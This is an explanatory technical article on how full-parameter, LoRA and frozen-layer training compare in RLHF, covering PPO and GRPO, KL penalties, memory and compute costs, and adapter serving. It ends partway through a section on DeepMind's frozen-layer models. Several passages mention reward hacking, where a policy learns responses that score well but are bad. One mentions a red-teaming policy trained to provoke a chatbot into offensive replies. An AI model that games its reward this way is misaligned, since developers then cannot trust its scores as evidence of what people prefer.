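# Full-Parameter, LoRA and Frozen-Layer Training in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

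## What RLHF trains, and how LoRA and frozen layers restrict it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers, most of them in large matrices, arranged in several dozen layers. Developers first set these weights by pretraining the model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. This makes the model good at continuing documents, but following instructions is a different skill, and RLHF is one of the main methods for teaching it.

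Developers can choose how many of a model's weights RLHF changes. Full-parameter training can adjust all of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights. Frozen-layer training adjusts some layers and keeps the others fixed.

### The three stages

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard three-stage recipe for RLHF, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, an instruction-following version of GPT-3.

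The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. Contractors write good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 in that project), and the pretrained model learns to imitate those answers.

In stage two people compare answers. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between four and nine responses to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. The developers then take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train this reward model so that the response people preferred gets the higher number. For a prompt x with preferred response y₁ and rejected response y₂, training minimises

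−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The gap between two scores is therefore the log odds that a person would prefer one response to the other. A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Only gaps carry information, so a reward of 3.1 means nothing until there is another score to set beside it.

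The third stage is reinforcement learning (RL). The model receives a prompt and writes a complete response, which the reward model scores in place of human raters. The episode ends with that score. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable.

A developer can choose between full training, LoRA and frozen layers separately at each stage. For example, they can use full-parameter training for supervised fine-tuning and then LoRA for RL. Here we discuss the choice at stage three.

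### The four models present during PPO

The usual algorithm for stage three in classic RLHF is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It needs at least four models, as Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, list them:

| Model | Starts as | During PPO | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy (or actor) | The supervised model from stage one | Trained | Writes the responses; this is the model the developer wants to keep |
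| Reference model | The same supervised model | Frozen | Shows how far the policy has moved |
| Reward model | The output of stage two | Frozen | Scores each finished response |
| Value model (or critic) | A copy of the reward model | Trained | Predicts, at each token, the reward the response will earn |

Two of the four models, the policy and the value model, change during training, and each can be trained in full, with LoRA or with some layers frozen. Santacroce and colleagues, for instance, use LoRA for both.

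### The reward and its penalty

The policy does not train on the reward model's score alone. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language models, already subtracted a charge for moving away from the original model, and later work kept it. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) for the reference model's probability. The penalized reward is

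R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

The average of that logarithm over responses sampled from the policy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference model. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities, and it has no upper limit. On average, the policy therefore trains on the reward minus β times the KL divergence, where the developer chooses β to set how strongly training penalizes moving away from the reference model.

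Implementations usually subtract the KL penalty at each token and add the reward model's score at the last token. Suppose the reference model gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the policy has raised it to 0.2. The natural logarithm of the ratio is about 0.69. With β at 0.02, the value used in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (Sun, Gupta and Iyyer, 2023), the penalty for that token is about 0.014. If the policy produces a token that it has made less probable, the penalty is negative and slightly increases the reward, but the average penalty over the policy's own responses is never below zero.

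*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps responses close to the sort of text the reward model was trained on. The reward model learned from rankings of ordinary responses, so its scores are unreliable for responses very different from those. A policy trained to raise the score will tend to find bad responses that score well, a failure known as reward hacking.

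### The clipped update

In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) designed PPO for simulated robots and Atari games, before it was used on language models. In each round, the policy writes a batch of responses, the other models score them, and the algorithm takes several gradient steps on that batch before sampling a new one. After the first step, the policy is no longer quite the model that wrote those responses, and Schulman and colleagues warn that repeated steps on the same data often lead to destructively large updates.

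Clipping is their remedy. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch, so that ρ starts at 1. Let A be the advantage, an estimate of how much better things went after this token than the value model had predicted. PPO maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits and ε is typically 0.2. If a token did better than predicted, A is positive, and the expression grows as the token becomes more probable, until ρ reaches 1.2. Beyond that it is flat and the token gives no further push. For a token that did worse than predicted the push stops at 0.8. The minimum covers the awkward case in which the other tokens in a batch drag a good token the wrong way, say to ρ = 0.5. The unclipped term is then the smaller one, and the gradient still pulls the token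 back up.

Clipping limits how far the policy moves in each round, while the KL penalty discourages it from moving far from a fixed starting point. Clipping measures change from the previous round's policy, so changes can add up over many rounds. A token whose probability rose 20% in each of ten rounds would go from 0.1 to about 0.62 without exceeding the clipping limit. Sun and colleagues point out that a clipped policy can still end up reward hacking after enough rounds.

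### GRPO and verifiable rewards

Much of the RL evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from a leaner setup, which differs from classic RLHF in two separate ways.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which keeps PPO's clipping but drops the value model. The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in that project). The advantage of each response is its reward minus the group's mean reward, all divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one response in four earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the first gets an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6 each. GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the training objective.

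The other change replaces the reward model with a checking function but keeps the RLHF objective. *Tulu 3* (2024) coined the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this method. A response to a mathematics problem receives a fixed reward if its final answer is correct and no reward otherwise.

The two changes often occur together. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, reports that most systems with verifiable rewards use GRPO. But neither change requires the other. The DeepSeekMath team ran GRPO with a trained reward model, and the Tülu 3 team ran PPO with a checker. Making both changes reduces the number of models needed. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that without a value model, the remaining copies of the language model are the policy and the reference model. Using a checker removes the reward model as well.

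The source of the reward is the more important difference when interpreting the evidence. A reward model becomes unreliable as responses grow unusual, while a program that compares a final number with the right answer mostly stays reliable, so one of the two reasons for penalizing drift is much weaker with such a program. Findings about how far a policy moves when a program checks its answers may not hold when a preference model scores them.

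### What each option lets change

W is a weight matrix of the policy at the start of RL, and W′ is the same matrix after RL.

Full-parameter training changes a weight matrix W to W′ = W + ΔW, where ΔW can be any matrix of the same shape, so each entry can change independently of the others.

LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed for fine-tuning in general, sets

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

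For a W with d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The developer chooses the rank r, which is usually much smaller than d and k. Training updates only A and B, together called the adapter, while W stays frozen. The constant α scales the adapter's contribution, and dividing α by r reduces the need to retune other settings when the rank changes.

B starts at zero and A starts at random values. The product BA is then zero, so the policy begins RL identical to the reference model, with a KL divergence of zero. If both started at zero, the policy would also match the reference model, but neither matrix could train, because each one's gradient is proportional to the other. With only B at zero, the first step changes B. Because W stays intact, Santacroce and colleagues can recover the reference model by switching off the policy's adapter, which avoids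 storing a second copy.

LoRA limits the rank of the change to each weight matrix W that has an adapter, and leaves the other matrices unchanged. Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, write this as a constraint that the rank of ΔW may not exceed r. The product BA will generally alter every entry of W a little, but every column of the change is a weighted sum of the same r columns. Hu and colleagues observe that with adapters on every matrix and a large enough r, LoRA can express roughly anything that full training can.

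In frozen-layer training, the developer picks a cut between layers, commonly keeps every layer below it fixed, and trains every layer above it without restriction. DeepMind researchers did this to save memory in three 2022 papers. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* froze the first 64 of 80 layers of its 70-billion-parameter dialogue model, and *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* did the same for its larger model. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* froze 48 of 80. All three used A2C (advantage actor-critic), another RL algorithm with a value function, and built that function as a small network on top of the policy's last layer instead of as a separate large network. If the policy and the reference model share the same frozen layers, they process a given text identically up to the cut and can differ only above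 it.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 weights. A rank-r adapter for a d × k matrix has r(d + k) weights. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses rank 8 and dimension 4,096 as an example, which gives 8 × 8,192 = 65,536 adapter weights, or 1/256 of the full count. The last column below is for a hypothetical model with 80 layers and one such matrix in each, though real layers hold several.

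| Option | Freedom of ΔW | Trained weights, one matrix | Trained weights, 80 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-parameter | Any matrix | 16,777,216 | 1.34 billion |
| LoRA, rank 8 | Any matrix of rank 8 or less | 65,536 | 5.2 million |
| First 64 layers frozen | Any matrix above the cut, zero below | 16,777,216 or 0 | 268 million |

These counts drive much of the difference in memory between the options, though the frozen weights still have to sit somewhere.

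### Four things to measure

The table shows which methods train fewer weights, but separate evidence is needed to show that those methods also change behaviour less, or are safer, because a training run has at least four outcomes that can vary separately. Sun and colleagues come close to inferring behaviour from weights when they hypothesise that LoRA itself acts as a regularizer because it leaves most of the pretrained parameters unchanged. They may be right, but the hypothesis needs to be tested on behaviour.

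The reward reached is the average score that the reward model or checker gives to responses on prompts held out from training. A reward model's score is a proxy for what people would prefer, and a high score can come from reward hacking. A run with a lower β may also score higher just because it lets the model drift further, so the rewards from two runs are hard to compare without knowing how far each model drifted.

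Drift is the change in the policy's outputs relative to the reference model, measured by KL divergence on a chosen set of prompts. The result depends on the prompts, so a low KL divergence on chat requests doesn't rule out a large change in the model's French.

Forgetting is the loss of abilities that the model had before RL. Ouyang and colleagues use "alignment tax" to mean the drop in performance that alignment training causes on other tasks, such as reading comprehension and translation from French. Forgetting has to be measured by testing the old abilities before and after RL, because a policy can drift far in tone and length and still translate as well as before, or stay close to the reference model on the training prompts and get worse at something those prompts don't exercise.

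Distance in weight space can be measured by the overall size of the weight change ΔW, its rank, or the share of weights that changed. A rank-8 adapter produces a ΔW of low rank, but that ΔW may still be large and alter a large share of the weights. None of these measures determines how the outputs change. Reordering a layer's hidden units, together with the weights that connect to them, changes many weights but leaves every output the same. Conversely, if a model's output layer has an adjustable offset for each token, increasing a single offset enough makes the model produce only that token.

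Before stage three, a developer therefore has to choose whether to train every weight, a low-rank addition to selected matrices, or every weight of selected layers. The choice depends on how much memory the available hardware has, and on what levels of reward, drift and forgetting the developer will accept to stay within it.

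## Working out the memory and compute each choice needs

Memory usually settles the choice before quality is considered, because a run that exceeds the GPU's memory stops with an error. Most of the GPUs in the experiments below have 48 or 80 gigabytes (GB). A policy with 7 billion weights, for example, needs 7 GB for each byte stored per weight, since a gigabyte is a billion bytes.

### What one weight costs

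Most developers train language models with Adam, an optimizer that sizes each weight's step from the history of that weight's gradients. They run it in mixed precision, with 16-bit numbers for the bulk of the arithmetic and 32-bit numbers where small differences have to survive. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on splitting training memory across GPUs, put the cost at 16 bytes per weight. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses that total and itemises it roughly like this:

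| Held in memory for one trained weight | Bytes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The weight, in 16 bits | 2 | The model computes with this copy |
| Its gradient, in 16 bits | 2 | Shows which way to move the weight |
| The master weight, in 32 bits | 4 | The optimizer adds its updates here, since many are too small to register in 16 bits |
| Adam's running average of the gradient | 4 | Smooths the direction of the step |
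| Adam's running average of the squared gradient | 4 | Sets the scale of the step |
| Total | 16 | |

A frozen weight needs only the 2 bytes in the first row, which must stay in memory because the model still computes with that weight. Freezing therefore saves 14 of the 16 bytes.

*ZeRO* uses GPT-2 as an example. The model's 1.5 billion weights take only 3 GB, yet standard software at the time could not train it on a 32 GB GPU. The weights and their training state together take 16 bytes per weight, or 24 GB, which leaves 8 GB for everything else.

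The 16 bytes are a convention, and developers can get by with less memory. *Miles v0.1* (RadixArk, 2026) describes an RL training system that can keep the optimizer's 12 bytes per weight on disk and load them piece by piece during the update, which makes updates slower. The system can also store Adam's two averages in 16 bits each, though the master weights have to stay at 32. RadixArk needed the disk for a run on GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion weights, even though it had 64 GPUs and split the optimizer state four ways. At 12 bytes per weight, the full optimizer state takes about 8.9 terabytes.

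### The bill for 7 billion weights

Full-parameter PPO trains both the policy and the value model, which take 7 × 16 = 112 GB each. The frozen reference and reward models take 7 × 2 = 14 GB each. The total is 252 GB, slightly more than three 80 GB GPUs can hold. This excludes activations, the intermediate results from each layer that the GPU keeps until the backward pass has used them. Activations grow with batch size and response length.

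With LoRA, all four models are frozen and take 4 × 14 = 56 GB, plus the adapters. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 Thinking Machines Lab post comparing LoRA with full training, counts 3 million adapter weights at rank 1 for Llama-3.1-8B, which is slightly larger than the example model. At 16 bytes each, these weights need 48 MB. A rank-256 adapter has 0.70 billion weights, so a rank-128 adapter would have about 0.35 billion and need 5.6 GB. Two rank-128 adapters, one for the policy and one for the value model, would add 11.2 GB, a fifth of the 56 GB.

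Now suppose the developer trains only the top 20% of the policy's weights. Those 1.4 billion weights take 22.4 GB and the 5.6 billion frozen ones take 11.2 GB, so the policy needs 33.6 GB, compared with 112 GB for full training. The reference model can share the frozen layers, so it adds only a 2.8 GB copy of the original top layers. If the value function is a small network on top of the policy, as in the DeepMind dialogue models, and the reward model is a separate 14 GB, the whole setup needs about 50 GB. Without sharing, two partly trained models and two frozen ones would need about 95 GB.

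| Setup, 7 billion weights per model | Memory before activations |
|---|---|
| PPO, full-parameter | 252 GB |
| PPO, top 20% trained in two models, nothing shared | 95.2 GB |
| PPO, top 20% of the policy trained, frozen layers shared, small value network | about 50 GB |
| PPO, LoRA, four copies | 56 GB + two adapters |
| GRPO with a checker, full-parameter | 126 GB |
| GRPO with a checker, LoRA, two copies | 28 GB + one adapter |

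The two GRPO rows have no value or reward model. Full training still needs 4.5 times as much memory as LoRA, the same ratio as for PPO, because PPO and GRPO each have as many trained models as frozen ones.

### From four copies to one

Four LoRA copies store many of the same weights more than once. Santacroce and colleagues already avoid a separate reference model by switching off the policy's adapter. The value model is copied from the reward model, so these two can share weights in the same way. With the adapter on, the shared model predicts the reward, and with it off, it scores the finished response. This cuts the four copies to two, or 28 GB in the example. Santacroce and colleagues report no loss of performance and a saving of about 20%, which is roughly what dropping a single 14 GB copy from their 68 GB run would save.

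Switching off the adapter recovers the reference model only if training has changed nothing else. kalomaze notes in *RL Learning with LoRA* that the RL framework prime-rl by default trains the small normalization layers and the output layer in full alongside the adapters. The model with its adapter off then differs slightly from the one RL started with, and a KL penalty computed against it would use a reference that changes during training. A developer who wants to avoid keeping a second copy of the model in memory has to freeze those layers too.

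The two remaining copies differ because one went through supervised fine-tuning and the other through reward-model training. To merge them, Santacroce and colleagues change the earlier stages. They train one model with two output layers, one that predicts the next token and one that gives a score, on the sum

L = L_text + γ · L_preference

where L_text is the usual loss for imitating good answers, L_preference is the reward model's loss, and γ is generally 0.1. PPO then attaches two adapters to this single model, a method they call Hydra-PPO. With the policy's adapter on, the model writes a response. With the value adapter on, it predicts the reward at each token. With both off, a single pass gives the reward model's score from one output layer and the reference model's probabilities from the other. The example now needs 14 GB plus two adapters.

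Merging the models makes training less flexible. The supervised stage needs pairs of better and worse answers, whereas ordinary supervised data has only good ones. The reward model also has to be as large as the policy. Many developers use a smaller reward model, so they would save less by merging.

Santacroce and colleagues measured the result on Llama 7B with a learned preference model, rank-128 adapters and sequences of 800 tokens. The figures are for each 80 GB A100 GPU in a machine with eight:

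| Method | Batch size | Models (GB) | Activations (GB) | Total (GB) | Inference (s per sample) | Update (s per sample) | Total (s per sample) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PPO (estimate) | 1 | 111.8 | 101.3 | 220 | – | – | – |
| LoRA-PPO, four copies | 1 | 53.2 | 12.5 | 68.0 | 17.23 | 1.52 | 18.75 |
| Hydra-PPO, two adapters | 4 | 15.9 | 52.8 | 71.1 | 4.88 | 1.59 | 6.47 |
| Hydra-PPO, one shared adapter | 4 | 14.3 | 51.4 | 67.9 | 4.63 | 0.38 | 5.01 |

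Hydra-PPO uses slightly more memory than LoRA-PPO because it uses the memory it saves to run larger batches. Loading one copy of the model instead of four freed 37 GB, enough for the activations of a batch of four. Time per sample fell by 65%, all of it during inference, when the models write and score responses. Updates took about as long as before. The speedup therefore came from larger batches, and LoRA helped by freeing memory for them.

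The first row is an estimate. Full PPO ran out of GPU memory, so Santacroce and colleagues measured it on OPT 1.3B, a model about a fifth of the size, and scaled the result up. Their 111.8 GB for the models is far lower than the 252 GB worked out above because their setup splits the optimizer state across all eight GPUs. Each GPU then holds 2 + 2 + 12/8 = 5.5 bytes per trained weight, which gives 77 GB for the two trained models and 105 GB with the frozen ones. The estimate for activations is harder to believe, since it falls from 101.3 GB with full training to 12.5 GB with LoRA. LoRA has to keep nearly the same intermediate results as full training because its adapters sit in the same layers and need the same inputs. The 220 GB figure is best treated as a rough estimate that full PPO needs well over the memory of two large GPUs.

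To compare quality, Santacroce and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the answers and turned the grades into an expected win rate for each method against the others. On Llama 7B, averaged over four datasets, Hydra-PPO reached 55.5%, LoRA-PPO 50.7% and the ordinary supervised model 48.6%. This lead can't be credited to sharing weights, because Hydra-PPO also starts from a different supervised model and trains against a different reward model, which was clearly more accurate on one of the datasets (85.5% against 76.8%). On OPT 1.3B the order reversed, with LoRA-PPO at 56.6% and Hydra-PPO at 52.3%, and the team suspects that a small model has trouble doing both jobs. None of these comparisons includes full-parameter RL, so they can't show how much quality LoRA loses.

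Sharing one adapter between the policy and the value model failed more clearly. It averaged 46.5% on Llama 7B, below the supervised model it started from. On StackExchange questions it fell to 40.4%, and the policy kept repeating its answers despite several attempts to fix this. The team also struggled to find settings that kept training stable. They speculate that combining the two roles amplifies PPO's existing instability. The second adapter added only 1.6 GB here, which is small next to a 14 GB model, so there is little reason to share one.

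### Memory in current frameworks

Newer RL systems keep another copy of the policy's weights in memory, because they generate responses with a separate inference engine, software built for fast generation, that loads its own copy. Tran and Yu (2026), in *EpiLoRA*, point out that two 16-bit copies of a 27-billion-parameter model exceed an 80 GB GPU. LoRA also allows the trainer and the engine to share one copy, because both need the same frozen weights. Tran and Yu let the trainer compute directly on the engine's copy, which they store in 8 bits, and train the 27-billion-parameter model with GRPO on a single 48 GB GPU, which is too small to hold even the model's 16-bit weights.

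Full training changes the weights at every step, so the trainer needs a copy separate from the generation engine's. When the two share GPUs, a common way to free space is to move the trainer's data out of GPU memory during generation. In *Miles v0.1*, this took 24 seconds for a 30-billion-parameter model, and moving the data back took 8.9 seconds. Keeping the optimizer state on disk cut these times to 5.2 and 1.3 seconds.

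A few recent projects have compared the memory use of LoRA and full training, all with rewards that a program can compute. kalomaze trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with one H100 GPU for training and another for generation. Full training could process one sequence of 4,096 tokens at a time without running out of memory, and LoRA could process four. That fits the byte count, since 4 billion weights take up 64 of an H100's 80 GB at 16 bytes each and 8 GB at 2 bytes each. *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026), a study of GRPO on a single 48 GB GPU, used LoRA because full training would not fit, and still had to limit each group to eight responses.

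*SRPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for long reasoning tasks, measured adapters of rank 64 and 128 and reports a memory reduction of 72–73%. But it also reports that its rank-128 run used 34% of the memory of full training, which would be a reduction of only 66%. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to its TRL training library, also found that LoRA used significantly less memory in a 500-step GRPO run on a 3-billion-parameter model.

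These savings are all well short of the eightfold difference between 16 bytes and 2, because activations, the engine's copy and the memory for text in progress don't shrink along with the optimizer state. According to Thinking Machines Lab's planning rule, full training usually needs ten times as many GPUs as generating from the same model, while LoRA needs only slightly more than generating does.

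### Why an update costs two thirds as much

LoRA saves much less computation than memory. Thinking Machines Lab calculates the compute savings by counting the multiply-adds (one multiplication and one addition each) needed to pass a single token through an N-by-N weight matrix W.

| Step | Full training | LoRA, rank R |
|---|---|---|
| Forward: multiply the input by W | N² | N² |
| Backward: pass the gradient to the layer below | N² | N² |
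| Backward: compute the gradient of W | N² | none |
| Forward and backward through A and B | none | 6NR |
| Total | 3N² | 2N² + 6NR |

LoRA skips only the third step, computing the gradient for W. The forward pass still uses W, and the backward pass must send the gradient through W to reach the adapters in lower layers. A and B have NR weights each, and each needs the same three operations that W needs in full training, for a total of 6NR.

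Dividing LoRA's total by the full-parameter total gives a ratio of 2/3 + 2R/N. When N is 4,096, the ratio is 0.67 at rank 8 and 0.73 at rank 128, and LoRA would stop saving compute at a rank of about 683. Thinking Machines Lab's count leaves out the computation in attention that compares tokens with one another. That computation uses no weight matrix, so LoRA doesn't reduce it, and the true ratio moves closer to 1 when responses are long.

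Frozen-layer training needs less compute by the same count. The backward pass can stop at the lowest trained layer, so each matrix below it adds only N² to the count. If the top 20% of layers are trained, the average per matrix is 0.8 × N² + 0.2 × 3N² = 1.4N², or 47% of full training. The frozen layers also don't need to keep their activations, which saves memory. LoRA in every layer saves neither this compute nor this memory.

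*Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counted the arithmetic needed to train a robot policy with about 676,000 weights. LoRA cut the arithmetic of the backward pass by 43–50%, close to the table's estimate of half, and added 0.6–7.3% to that of the forward pass. It had a negligible effect on actual training speed.

### Why a whole run saves less

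The two-thirds result, which Hugging Face summarises as LoRA "using only ~67% of the compute", applies only to training passes. In PPO, the policy must also generate each response, and the reference, reward and value models must then process it. Each of these is a forward pass that takes N² per matrix. If the policy and value models then train on the response once each, a full-parameter step takes 4 + 6 = 10 units of N² per token and a LoRA step takes 4 + 4 = 8, or 80% as much, leaving out the adapters.

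Writing a response is slow for the amount of arithmetic it takes, because the model writes one token at a time and the GPU fetches all the weights from memory again for each token. Reading a finished response takes only one pass. A few long responses can also delay the whole step. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports a step with Llama-3.1-8B in which half the responses finished within 10 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last one took about 123.

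In that project's runs with Qwen2.5-7B, generation took 58–71% of the measured step time. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) found 65–72% in two setups. The share rises with response length. *History Rhymes* (2025) measured 84% for a code model and 91% for a mathematics model with responses of up to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% at 32,000 or more. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, collects earlier measurements ranging from roughly 70% to over 90%.

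Most of these runs trained models on reasoning, where responses are long. Chat responses are shorter, so generation may take a smaller share of the time in preference-based RLHF. In the one preference-based run measured here, LoRA-PPO on Llama 7B, inference still took 92% of the time, but that run generated one response at a time per GPU, which is about the least efficient way to generate.

Suppose, generously, that everything other than generation is training and that LoRA makes it a third shorter.

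| Share of the step spent on training | Time saved by LoRA | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 1.11× |
| 15% | 5% | 1.05× |
| 8% | 2.7% | 1.03× |

In practice, LoRA can cut update time by more than a third, because it also exchanges fewer gradients between GPUs and updates less optimizer state. Google researchers who ran RLHF with both LoRA and full training measured speed-ups of 1.05 to 1.3 times with LoRA, and its peak memory was 73–80% of full training's.

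LoRA can also make generation slower. If the engine keeps the adapter separate from the base weights, every adapted matrix needs two extra small multiplications, and at small batch sizes the GPU spends more time starting them than doing them. Tran and Yu measured this on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answering one request at a time, using the vLLM engine's default settings. A rank-64 adapter added 16% to the latency with 16-bit base weights, 26% with 8-bit weights and 43% with 4-bit weights. The percentage rises because the adapter adds nearly the same amount of time in each case, while the base model runs faster at lower precision. If generation takes 70% of a step, a 16% slowdown adds about 11% to the whole step, which cancels the 10% saved in training.

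That is close to a worst case, since RL normally generates in large batches. Software can also remove much of the overhead. Tran and Yu start the adapter's first multiplication while the GPU is still reading the base weights, which cuts the time the adapter adds on an H100 from 53 to 12 microseconds per layer. The older solution is to add the adapter into the base weights before generating, so that generation needs no extra work. With 8-bit or 4-bit weights, however, rounding can erase the update, because an entry changes only if its update is larger than half the gap between neighbouring values.

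Some systems run generation and training at the same time on separate GPUs. In these systems, a faster update shortens the run only if the generating GPUs were waiting for the trainer. If generation is the bottleneck, a developer gains more by using LoRA's savings to move GPUs from training to generation.

### Sending and serving adapters

After an update, the new policy has to reach the machines that generate responses. With full training this means sending every weight. *Miles v0.1* reports how long it takes between groups of H100 machines, using either an ordinary broadcast, which sends everything to every GPU, or direct writes that send each GPU only the part it needs:

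| Model | Broadcast | Direct writes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 2.67 s | 2.16 s |
| GLM-5, 744 billion | 58.30 s | 8.48 s |
| Kimi K2, 1 trillion | 53.28 s | 7.23 s |

RadixArk's run on GLM-5.2, which is the same size as GLM-5, had a median step time of 263 seconds on newer hardware. A transfer of nearly a minute is a serious delay compared with that step time, while an 8-second transfer is minor.

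With LoRA, only the adapter has to be sent between machines. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million weights, which take about 6 MB in 16 bits, compared with 16 GB for the full model. A rank-128 adapter takes about 0.7 GB. The smaller transfer helps developers most when the connections between their machines are slow. Developers with fast networks can already transfer the full model in seconds, and full-parameter training can also send only the weights whose stored values changed.

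Adapters also let several training jobs share one model. Thinking Machines Lab notes that an inference server can hold many adapters and generate from all of them in the same batch. RadixArk's system has an experimental mode that extends this to training. Each adapter has its own data, reward and optimizer state, and all of them share one copy of the base model. Ten fully trained variants of the 7-billion-parameter policy would take 140 GB just to load. Ten rank-1 adapters would take 14 GB for the shared base and about 60 MB for the adapters themselves.

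Yu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MARLaaS*, used this to fill idle time. They trained several tasks with checkable rewards on one cluster, and reported that generation and calls to outside tools took 10 to 100 times as long as the updates. While one task waits for a search result or its next update, the others generate from the same base model. For a 14-billion-parameter model learning to use search, total training time fell from 24.5 hours, with tasks run one after another on separate GPUs for training and generation, to 3.7 hours. The fairer comparison is with tasks run one after another on shared GPUs, which took 12.7 hours. Batching the adapters together but keeping all tasks synchronized took 16.2 hours, so most of the gain depended on letting each task proceed at its own pace. A developer training a single policy would see none of this gain, because it requires several tasks that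 share a base model.

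## Freezing layers: which ones, and what is known of the effect

It is easy to calculate how much memory freezing layers saves, but much less certain how freezing affects the policy, because reports from DeepMind's early projects include no full-parameter run for comparison.

### How the shared trunk works

Suppose the policy has L layers and the developer cuts after layer k. Layers 1 to k, the trunk, keep their weights, and the optimizer receives only the weights above them. For a text x, the trunk computes one vector per token, written h = f(x). The upper layers turn those vectors into next-token probabilities:

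π = g(h; θ) and π_ref = g(h; θ₀)

Here θ₀ stands for the upper layers' weights at the start of RL and θ for their current values.

After the policy generates a response, the system runs the prompt and response through the trunk once. It then sends the trunk's output, h, through both the trained upper layers and a stored copy of the original ones. The difference between the two sets of probabilities gives the KL penalty. The backward pass stops at layer k + 1. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a function that builds this kind of reference model, a frozen copy that can share layers with the model being trained.

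The value function can also use the trunk. In DeepMind's setup it is attached to the policy's last layer, so both train the same upper layers. Santacroce and colleagues had trouble when the policy and value function shared one LoRA adapter, so a developer who sees unstable training could try giving the value function its own upper layers.

PPO usually makes several passes over each batch of responses, and the trunk's output is the same every time, so the system can store h and skip the trunk after the first pass. At a width of 4,096 and 16 bits per number, this takes about 8 kilobytes per token, or 4 GB for 500 responses of 1,000 tokens. *Rethinking the Potential of Layer Freezing for Efficient DNN Training* (2025), which covers deep networks generally, reports that one earlier system lost a lot of accuracy when it stored outputs this way, and that another worked only on a very small dataset.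 Dataset size matters less in RL because the stored vectors are needed for just one batch. If the model uses no random dropout, they should also match what a new pass would compute, apart from rounding.

Some models use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to produce output probabilities. If the developer trains that matrix as part of the top of the model, the trunk's input changes too, and the policy and reference model no longer share h. To keep h shared, the developer has to freeze the matrix or give the model a separate copy for its output.

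### Why developers train the last layers

Training only the last layers saves the most computation. In an 80-layer model, if the developer trains only the last 16 layers, the training passes take about 47% as much computation as in full training, by the earlier count of multiply-adds. Training only the first 16 raises this to about 73%, because the gradient has to pass through the other 64 layers to reach them. It also makes the policy and the reference model differ from the first layer on, so they can't share a trunk.

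The other usual argument comes from transfer learning, where developers adapt a pretrained network to a new task. According to *Rethinking the Potential of Layer Freezing for Efficient DNN Training*, the lower layers of a pretrained network already encode general features, so they need less training. This assumption is plausible for a language model in RLHF, though the model's upper layers also hold plenty of general knowledge.

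In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) give some evidence of what different layers do in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They skipped one layer at a time in a model that had not yet gone through RL. Its accuracy on text-only mathematics depended mostly on the last third of the layers, and much less on the early ones. But a layer can be essential to a model's reasoning without needing to change during RL, so this result can't settle which layers to freeze.

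Freezing the trunk fixes the vectors that the upper layers receive for each prompt. If two prompts produce the same vectors at the last frozen layer, training the layers above cannot make the policy respond to them differently. Exact matches are unlikely, but the trunk may represent a distinction too faintly for the upper layers to use it easily. Suppose RLHF should teach a model to treat sincere and sarcastic requests differently, but the trunk barely represents sarcasm. The upper layers must then be trained to detect it from whatever information about the words remains, using 16 layers instead of 80.

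Training only the upper layers can still change behaviour a great deal. These layers set the probability of every token, and each token the policy writes goes back through the frozen layers as input for the next one. If the policy learns to write out intermediate steps, for example, the frozen layers process those steps too.

### The DeepMind models and trlX

DeepMind's three frozen-layer projects from 2022 used these settings:

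| Policy | Parameters | Layers frozen | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming policy | 280 billion | 64 of 80 | Classifier of offensive replies |
| GopherCite | 280 billion | 48 of 80 | Learned preference model |
| Sparrow | 70 billion | 64 of 80 | Learned preference and rule models |

The red-teaming policy, from *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, wrote questions meant to provoke a chatbot into offensive replies. Its training minimised α times a KL term plus (1 − α) times the A2C loss, and the team tried three values of α. This turned out to be an informative test of freezing, even though the team didn't intend it as one:

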